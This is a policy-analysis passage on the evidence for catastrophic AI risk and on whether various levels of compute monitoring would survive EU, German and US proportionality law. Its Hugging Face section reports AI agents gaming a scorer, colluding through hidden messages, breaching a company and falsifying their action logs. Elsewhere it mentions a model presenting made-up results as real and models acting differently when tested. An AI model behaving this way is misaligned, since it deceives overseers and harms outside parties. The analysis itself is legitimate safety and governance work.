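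Scientists have sometimes accepted controls before any accident. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. The National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines for federally funded laboratories in 1976. The danger was still largely hypothetical, but the guidelines mostly burdened the researchers who wanted to run the experiments, and officials relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms failed to appear.

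Select-agent law similarly requires a review of the list at least every two years. That would be slow for AI. If better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to about a sixth over two years.

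## What evidence is there that AI systems could cause a catastrophe?

There is good evidence that AI systems can carry out some of the steps toward a catastrophe, and much less evidence that anyone will complete the rest. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because AI agents have already broken into a real company, and weakest for a permanent loss of control. It comes from capability tests, trials of whether AI helps people do harmful tasks, developers' declarations that a model has reached a risk threshold, real incidents, and expert forecasts.

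### Capability tests

Testers give a model questions or tasks that represent part of a dangerous project and compare its results with those of human experts. In biology, they mostly ask about laboratory work. In cybersecurity, they build a network with known flaws and let the model attack it.

OpenAI ran both kinds of test on ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user, before releasing it in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the product, the agent beat the human average of 40 percent on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. It also did better than about four in five PhD scientists on questions about unwritten laboratory know-how. But it scored below the 42 percent median of 19 PhD scientists when it had to explain in its own words how to repair a faulty procedure.

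Scores like these show that a model has knowledge that used to take years of training to acquire, but they don't show that someone could use it to make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

A test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. ChatGPT agent could look up some answers online, and answers that anyone can find with a search engine add little danger. In some tests, OpenAI used a version of the model that was trained not to refuse requests and is not available to the public. In one exercise, ChatGPT agent failed to run a piece of software and presented made-up results as real, which a careless grader might have accepted.

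Tests can also miss abilities. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what its models can do, because better instructions, further training or more time might bring out more. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the chance that Anthropic's models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

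The test results also go out of date quickly. In July 2025, none of the OpenAI models tested could complete either of two simulated network attacks unless the testers supplied part of the solution. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released a model that it judged able to attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

### Trials with people

A trial can measure whether people do better with a model's help. Researchers give one group of volunteers an AI model and another group only the internet, set both the same task, and compare the results. They call the difference "uplift".

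Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had participants write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those who had only the internet. That is a large effect, but the participants did not have to carry out their plans.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research group Active Site, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without access. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success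 on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

These results are compatible, because a model may greatly improve a written plan and still be of little use to someone who has never handled cells.

A trial understates the danger if a real attacker is more skilled or persistent than the volunteers, and overstates it if the organizers supply materials that an attacker would struggle to get. Trials are also slow. Active Site published its results in February 2026, about half a year after the experiment, and developers had released better models by then.

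A cheaper method is to ask experts how much a model would help. OpenAI had seven biosecurity specialists spend three to five hours each with ChatGPT agent. They thought it would be most useful to graduate students and others who already had laboratory experience. The agent still made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The specialists gave informed opinions rather than measurements, but their opinions help identify who might benefit, which an average score does not.

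### Developers' declarations

The largest developers have written policies that define dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each requires. Company officials review the tests and trials to decide whether a new model has reached one of these levels.

The two best-known declarations of 2025 were precautionary. In one, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. Its policy required these safeguards if a model reached a threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or if the company had not yet shown that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had been able to rule out the need for the safeguards for its previous model, but not for Opus 4. It reserved the right to relax them if further tests were reassuring.

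OpenAI did much the same two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, which its policy defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold and that several small improvements together could be enough to cross it. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought that releasing the model without extensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

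Both declarations show that the people with the best access to a model could not rule out the danger. That is weaker than a finding that the danger exists, and it depends on how much proof of safety the company requires. A very cautious company would declare a threshold met on almost no evidence of danger.

By September 2026 the declarations had become more definite. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, though it was somewhat uncertain. Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. Anthropic kept this arrangement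 in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its GPT-6 Astra model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

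Commercial interests can distort these declarations in either direction. A company might exaggerate a model's dangers to make the model seem more capable, or play them down to avoid costly safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were safe enough. The companies also set their own thresholds and can change them, as Anthropic did in its August report for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders may also be unable to check the safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, objects that nobody outside OpenAI could disprove a claim by the company that it had met its security standard.

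Independent scientists reviewed much of this evidence in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel. The scientists concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working for long periods without supervision. They published the report in February, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

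BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary, highlights figures on specialized biological AI tools, such as those that design proteins. Of the best-performing tools, 23 percent had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. Only 3 percent of 375 tools had any safeguards. The summary also notes that developers could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. This relies on the same declarations that the companies made in 2025, so it is not a separate finding.

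### The break-in at Hugging Face

Incidents show what AI systems do outside a controlled test, although the most serious one so far began as a test. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Some exercises had been made impossible by mistake, and agents given these began looking for ways to cheat.

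OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spend six days on its premises investigating the behavior of AI agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a system for installing software. Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents joined even though they had recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task.

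The agents divided up the work. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board, and some agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the rest. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

The attack is strong evidence for two steps in a loss-of-control scenario, because hundreds of AI agents pursued a goal nobody had given them and got past barriers meant to contain them. It is much weaker evidence about mass harm. The agents were trying to pass a test, the investigators did not find that they wanted to hurt anyone, and their activity declined as their runs ended. A system beyond human control would have to keep running after its operators tried to stop it, and the investigation did not show that these agents could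 do that. But an attack on a hospital could kill people even if the attacker were only trying to get a better score.

The investigation had limits. METR had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and it says those agents are often unreliable. OpenAI's data left out a small part of the activity, and the investigation did not cover a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

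The incident also affected how Anthropic and OpenAI describe risk. In its September system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

### Broken cryptography and attempted misuse

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had separately turned up mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. The flaws do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

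Progress had been fast. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither finding affected any system in use, whereas the December findings concern cryptography people rely on now.

They show that AI can discover weaknesses in something that almost every bank, hospital and government depends on, but not that an attacker could use those weaknesses to kill large numbers of people. The companies have not published their methods or named the algorithms. This secrecy protects the public, but it also prevents outside experts from estimating how much damage an attack would do. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled the markets.

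The incidents in biology so far have been attempts. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic had caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous research. This is evidence that capable people want such help, which no laboratory test can show, but not that any of them succeeded. Some dangerous research also has medical or defensive uses.

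Counts of incidents are probably too low, because companies can only report misuse they detect and may prefer not to report it. But people can also give a dramatic incident too much weight. If an agent hacks a company during a hacking exercise, that may be weak evidence of how an agent that answers customers' emails would behave.

### Expert forecasts

Tests and incidents don't give a probability of catastrophe, so researchers have asked experts for one. The answers vary enormously:

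| Forecasters | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment through AI | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| 2022 forecasting tournament | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% |
| 2022 forecasting tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
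| Two small groups who debated for weeks, published in 2024 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Worried group 20%, skeptical group 0.12% |
| Biosecurity and biology experts, 2025 | A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people, per year | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists |

Grace and colleagues ran the survey of AI researchers and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the other projects. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of forecasting political and economic events.

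The averages don't show how much the estimates differ. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent of the AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In the 2024 project, the worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times the skeptical group's after weeks of discussion.

Forecasts reflect what informed people believe, and their answers can depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in general, but 10 percent for the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Different researchers answered each version, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. Estimates may also be too high because people who worry about AI are more likely to study the subject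 or answer a survey about it.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. The typical biology expert in the 2025 study did not expect AI to match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but a model had apparently already done so. Forecasters who underestimate AI's abilities may still be right about how many people it will kill.

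The epidemic forecast is the most useful for policy because researchers can test for its trigger. It implies that AI at that level adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The same experts thought the risk would fall back to about 0.4 percent with both safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, neither of which involves monitoring compute.

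Some experts warn of danger without giving a number. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies wrote that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). People can at least check this prediction fairly soon.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

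The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but AI has never caused an extinction and no other event is similar enough. The second is to calculate the risk from well-tested physics, as astronomers do for asteroids, but AI has no comparable theory. The third is personal judgment, which they think puts a number on a guess without making it more reliable.

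A forecaster's good record on other questions is little reason to trust their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, because nobody can measure skill at judging very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance, another gives each a 0.01 percent chance, and none of them happens. The chance of seeing no disasters was 37 percent by the first forecaster's estimates and 99 percent by the second's. That result favors the second forecaster by less than three to one, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

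Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a democratic government owes the people whose freedom it restricts an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that a number its own author cannot justify does not meet this standard. Courts demand something similar in proportionality review.

One reply is that ignoring an unreliable estimate amounts to treating the risk as zero, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with terrorist attacks. The blogger Scott Alexander defends numerical estimates more generally, arguing that people can state their beliefs more clearly with numbers than with words like "unlikely". This is a good reason for experts to give numbers, but it doesn't show that the numbers are accurate enough to justify restricting anyone.

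Another reply is that policy may need only a lower bound on the risk. The skeptical group's estimate of 0.12 percent by 2100 is roughly one in 63,000 a year. If the catastrophe killed eight billion people and monitoring reduced its probability by a tenth, monitoring would save more than 12,000 lives a year on average, enough to justify considerable expense. But nobody has shown that 0.12 percent is more reliable than 0.00012 percent, at which monitoring would save only about 13 lives a year.

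A better reply is to use narrower forecasts, such as the one about epidemics. Experts can base that estimate on many past epidemics and revise it as test results come in. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger against a single probability of human extinction than against a narrower forecast, and it does not affect the evidence from tests, trials and incidents.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) recommends collecting more evidence to reduce the uncertainty, through research into AI risks, monitoring of how people use AI, and incident reporting.

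### Who holds the evidence

Developers hold most of the best evidence and decide how much of it to publish. The clearest example is METR's study of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speed-up could contribute to a loss of control, because AI systems that improve their successors could advance faster than people can supervise them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI's help. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, so the change might not have shown up in reports of chip-hours.

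METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. It found that AI R&D had sped up by a factor of about two, within a range that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives as roughly 1.3 to 3. Because of the redactions, readers can't examine most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR also warned that much of the redacted material was open to more than one interpretation.

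The redactions can change a reader's impression, though they may be justified because publishing the details could speed up the race that worries people. In its public report in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that was still less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in the private version that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed that factor, although it thought its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

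METR (2025) found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with loosely worded questions.

Outside evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. METR takes no payment for these assessments, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information and limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR acknowledged that it considered the risk that companies would stop inviting investigators when it made some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

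A legislature could demand the full assessment without waiting for an invitation to read it. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let lawmakers read the assessment without making it public.

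## What evidence would justify each level of compute monitoring?

Current evidence would probably justify level 1 monitoring, which covers who customers are and how much compute they use. It might justify some reports on what a workload is for (level 2), but not routine inspection of code, data or logs (level 3). A government must show both that an AI system is dangerous and that monitoring computing power would help prevent the harm.

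### Five links that each need proof

The government's full argument has five links:

1. A dangerous capability exists or is near.
2. That capability could cause mass harm.
3. The harm would come through large-scale compute.
4. Monitoring would reveal the danger in time.
5. Somebody could then act to stop it.

Suppose an expert finds every link plausible and gives them the invented probabilities below. Each figure assumes that the earlier links hold.

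| Link | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 90% | 90% |
| Mass harm | 60% | 60% |
| Large-scale compute | 70% | 70% |
| Revealed in time | 50% | 80% |
| Action possible | 70% | 70% |
| **All five** | **13%** | **21%** |

Each link is at least 50 percent likely, but the argument as a whole is probably wrong because every link must hold. Five links at 51 percent each would give only about 3 percent. Level 3 improves the fourth link and no others, so the extra intrusion adds only 8 percentage points.

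A legislature might reasonably accept a 13 percent chance of being right if the catastrophe would kill millions and the reports cost little. Better evidence would probably help most on detection. Complete certainty about the capability would raise the level 1 total by only about 1.5 percentage points, while a better detection method could raise it by several times as much. Most published research on AI risk concerns the first link.

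The third link differs most between scenarios. A terrorist who gets help with a pathogen from a public chatbot needs an ordinary subscription, not thousands of rented chips, so no cloud provider would report him. Monitoring could help only indirectly, by showing regulators which companies train models that powerful and therefore whose safeguards to check. It would be more useful against a group that trains its own hacking model or runs thousands of agents at once. An escaped AI system might run on computers it had broken into, and the provider would then list its chip-hours under the hacked customer's name.

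For the fifth link to hold, an agency needs staff who can recognize a dangerous project from a report, and the legal power to pause that project. A law that only created a register would leave this link unproved.

### How closely does compute track danger?

Lawmakers who wrote the first compute thresholds assumed that models become more capable mainly through larger training runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that this assumption might be failing. Developers were shifting from larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, to methods such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

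*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on December 4 by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives figures that support the warning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. A developer can therefore build a leading model without reaching the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Kaplan credits fast progress in algorithms, but he still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

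Regulators could instead measure pretraining loss, which is how poorly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers use it to pace themselves, with each company stopping at a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Kaplan points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks such as writing code. Anthropic's older models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. These comparisons are rough because the two companies measure loss on different data and the test conditions varied.

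A limit on loss might also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models, tests of whether those models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much of the development work AI does, none of which appears in a cloud provider's billing records.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, called the Anthropic figures bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Suppose the strongest model took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods cut that to a third. A rival would still need 10^26, which would keep 10,000 chips of the kind described earlier busy for about 290 days, and a level 1 report would reveal a project of that size. After another tenfold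 improvement, 1,000 chips could do the same work in the same time. That would be much harder to pick out among ordinary customers.

A count of operations in the final training run also omits the experiments that lead up to it. METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers work faster will also give them more chips for experiments, and that accounting for the extra chips reduces AI's share to less than half. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labor alone speeds up progress by 46 percent, and doubling both inputs doubles it.

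If Tadepalli is right, regulators would learn more from a customer's total chip-hours than from reports on single large runs. Level 1 would supply that total for rented chips. It would miss companies that own their data centers, such as Google and Meta, unless the legislature extended it to them.

A government could also lower the threshold, but it would then collect data on more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. These developers' share may have grown since then, but a low threshold would still reach many other users.

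### A method for comparing measures

The EU already has to decide how much testing it can demand from AI developers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the models' systemic risks. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, turn the steps of proportionality review into a method for choosing among such evaluations. Many of these researchers work for the European Commission, but they wrote in a personal capacity, according to the Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026).

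An evaluation is **suitable** if it gives enough information about a particular risk. It should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in a model's ability, specific to that risk, and rigorous. It is **necessary** if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes money, time, and intrusiveness, such as access to sensitive parts of a model. At the **balancing** step, the regulator asks whether the information is worth the burden, given how likely and severe the harm is, how confident the estimates are, and how much the company can afford.

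Mougan and colleagues apply this to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval takes few resources to run and shows the model which pieces of code contain the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. BountyBench is closer to real security work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to require the most resources. All three can be necessary, since each provides a level of information that the others can't match at a lower burden. A regulator might begin with the least demanding test and require the others only if the results are worrying. Mougan and colleagues think this approach also respects the precautionary principle, because testing continues until the regulator is confident enough about the risk.

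Each level of monitoring has different weaknesses under the same four criteria for suitability. Level 1 data is rigorous, since providers already measure chip-hours for billing, but it is not very specific, because a weather forecast and a hacking model might use the same number of chip-hours. It is also not very sensitive, because the figure stays the same when a better algorithm makes those chip-hours more dangerous. Level 2 data is more specific but less rigorous, because customers describe their own work. Level 3 data is the most specific, though encryption may prevent inspectors from reading it.

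At the necessity step, a court would compare level 3 with direct access to developers. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organizations. These evaluators would have roughly the same access as its internal risk teams and would track figures such as how the company divides its compute. If every large developer did this, a regulator could learn most of what it wanted without opening other customers' files. But the arrangement is voluntary and would not expose a developer who wanted to stay hidden, so a government could argue that it is less intrusive than level 3 but not equally effective.

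The staged approach also works fairly well for compute monitoring. An agency could start with level 1 reports, ask about the purpose of an unusual project, and seek a warrant to inspect its contents if the answers were suspicious. But finding large projects through level 1 reports doesn't show that small ones are safe. Low chip use is much less reassuring than a model's failure on an easy test, because the customer may have better algorithms or may be adapting a powerful model that somebody else trained.

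Mougan and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good way to measure how much information an evaluation provides or to weigh that against its burden. A court would find monitoring harder to assess than evaluations, because their method mostly counts burdens on the developer. Level 3 would also burden users whose messages happen to be in the logs, and EU judges give authorities less discretion when a measure limits privacy.

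### Three levels against four legal standards

No court appears to have ruled on a law like the one tested here, so the table contains reasoned predictions. It assumes that the threshold is high and that the government justifies the law by citing the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, for which the evidence is best. Each cell also lists the evidence that is still missing, except one where better evidence would probably not help.

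| Standard | Level 1: identity and quantity | Level 2: purpose | Level 3: content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU precaution:** scientific evidence that goes beyond hypothesis | Probably enough. Missing: an independent risk assessment | Perhaps enough. Missing: evidence that customers' answers would reveal danger | Not enough. Missing: proof that milder measures would fail |
| **EU data retention:** a genuine threat shown by concrete circumstances | Probably lawful without such a threat, because the data reveals little about private life. Missing: a clear link between the threshold and the danger | Doubtful. Missing: a concrete threat to the country, or better evidence for targeting these customers | Not enough. General access to private messages would probably be unlawful even if the threat were proved |
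| **German danger thresholds:** specific facts about a case, with more latitude for business regulation | Probably enough as business regulation. Missing: a finding that large training runs are a special source of danger | Perhaps enough if developers describe their own work. Missing: the same finding | Not enough for users' data. Missing: facts about a particular project |
| **US special needs:** a realistic way for serious harm to occur in the setting searched | Probably enough, if the reports are a search at all. Missing: a chance to contest demands | Probably enough if the answers are simple facts. Missing: a link between types of workload and harm | Probably not enough. Missing: a realistic danger from ordinary customers, and a narrower way to search |

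Level 1 does well on proportionality mostly because it reveals little. If the government relied only on the risk of a permanent loss of control, an EU court might find even the level 1 evidence too hypothetical. At level 3, the US prediction is the least certain. A law that covered only frontier developers' own code and required administrative warrants would be a much closer case in US courts, partly because they have accepted evidence from attacks in other places. In Germany, officials acting as business regulators might be able to inspect the same code.

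A trial could supply much of the missing evidence for level 2. Researchers could give cloud providers a mixture of disguised workloads and measure how often the providers recognized the dangerous ones. Suppose 5 customers out of 10,000 are running dangerous projects, and the reports flag 90 percent of these and 5 percent of everyone else. An agency would then receive about 504 alerts, of which four or five would be correct. If it followed every alert with a level 3 inspection, it would read the files of about 500 innocent customers. A judge could assess those figures without deciding how likely an AI catastrophe is.

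More evidence about AI in general would not help justify level 3 as much. Facts about one customer could justify reading that customer's files, but the search would no longer be suspicionless.

### How existing laws define the risk

Legislatures have already had to decide how much danger justifies duties on AI developers, and none of the main laws requires a probability. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one. The risk must be that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also fall into one of three groups:

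- The model gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or something like murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A government could show that a risk meets this definition more easily than it could prove a risk of extinction. An attack on a large hospital network could kill more than 50 people, and regulators can test several of the steps in such an attack. The law excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, so a model that repeats a textbook does not count.

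SB 53 also requires relatively little of large developers, who must publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains the law as a response to a dilemma. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed. California therefore makes companies disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and lets public bodies check it. New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

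The California law has relevant gaps. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below that threshold, although a developer with even one larger model still has duties under the law. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the hack by OpenAI's agents either, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Much of the duty to report incidents applies only when someone is killed or injured, and the hack hurt nobody. On November 18 the state announced further steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

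The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "systemic risk". This covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models that could significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California figure.

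The Commission's powers over these developers go much further than California's. It can demand documents and other information, and if these are not enough to judge whether a developer has complied, it can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel, and it can ask for access to source code.

This resembles level 3 in that officials can examine a company's code without suspecting a crime. But they examine a known developer's model, usually after seeking answers in documents, and they have no general right to inspect a cloud provider's other customers. An EU government that wanted level 3 would have to explain why these powers are not enough. Its best answer would be that they don't work against unidentified developers, but level 1 is a less intrusive way to identify them.

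### Who should bear the burden of proof?

When the evidence is incomplete, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they could not rule out a new model helping novices make biological weapons. That statement is rather weak evidence if the government has to prove danger, but it is close to an admission that the developer cannot prove safety if the burden falls on the developer.

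A government that limits rights normally has to justify the limit, but developers hold most of the best evidence about AI. One solution is to separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade the judge. The government would still have to show that the threat is real and that monitoring would help. A developer that challenged the law would have to hand over its relevant test results. If it refused without a good reason, the judge could infer that the results were unfavorable, as courts already do in ordinary civil cases.

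Shifting the burden of proof would be fair to a company that builds frontier models, because it knows more about them than anyone else. A film studio has no special knowledge of AI risk and could hardly prove that no other customer will misuse rented chips, so shifting the burden to it would be unfair. The government should keep the whole burden for most cloud customers.

A rule about withheld results could also discourage companies from running tests, because a company can't be forced to disclose results that don't exist. The legislature could avoid this by requiring the tests, as the EU does for the most advanced models. The government should not benefit from its own ignorance either. If it had never used its powers to request information from developers, a judge would have good reason to doubt its claim that only level 3 could reveal the danger. The European Court of Human Rights rejected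 a similar excuse from Italy, which had failed to investigate toxic waste.

### Using secret or redacted evidence

Some of the evidence would be secret because it came from intelligence agencies, and some because it could help competitors or attackers. Courts have more experience with secret intelligence than with the second kind of evidence. In the second *Kadi* case (2013), about a man on a terrorist sanctions list, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority may withhold material from the person affected if disclosure would endanger security. The judges must still be able to check that at least one of the authority's reasons has a solid factual basis. If the authority will not show them the material, they must decide the case without it.

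In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), a case brought by detainees from Belmarsh prison, the European Court of Human Rights held that a security-cleared lawyer can challenge secret evidence on a person's behalf, but the person must know enough about the allegations to give that lawyer useful instructions. Giving useful instructions is easier when the government accuses someone of a specific act. A cloud company could respond to the claim that its chips trained a hacking model, but it would struggle to respond to the claim that classified tests show AI is dangerous.

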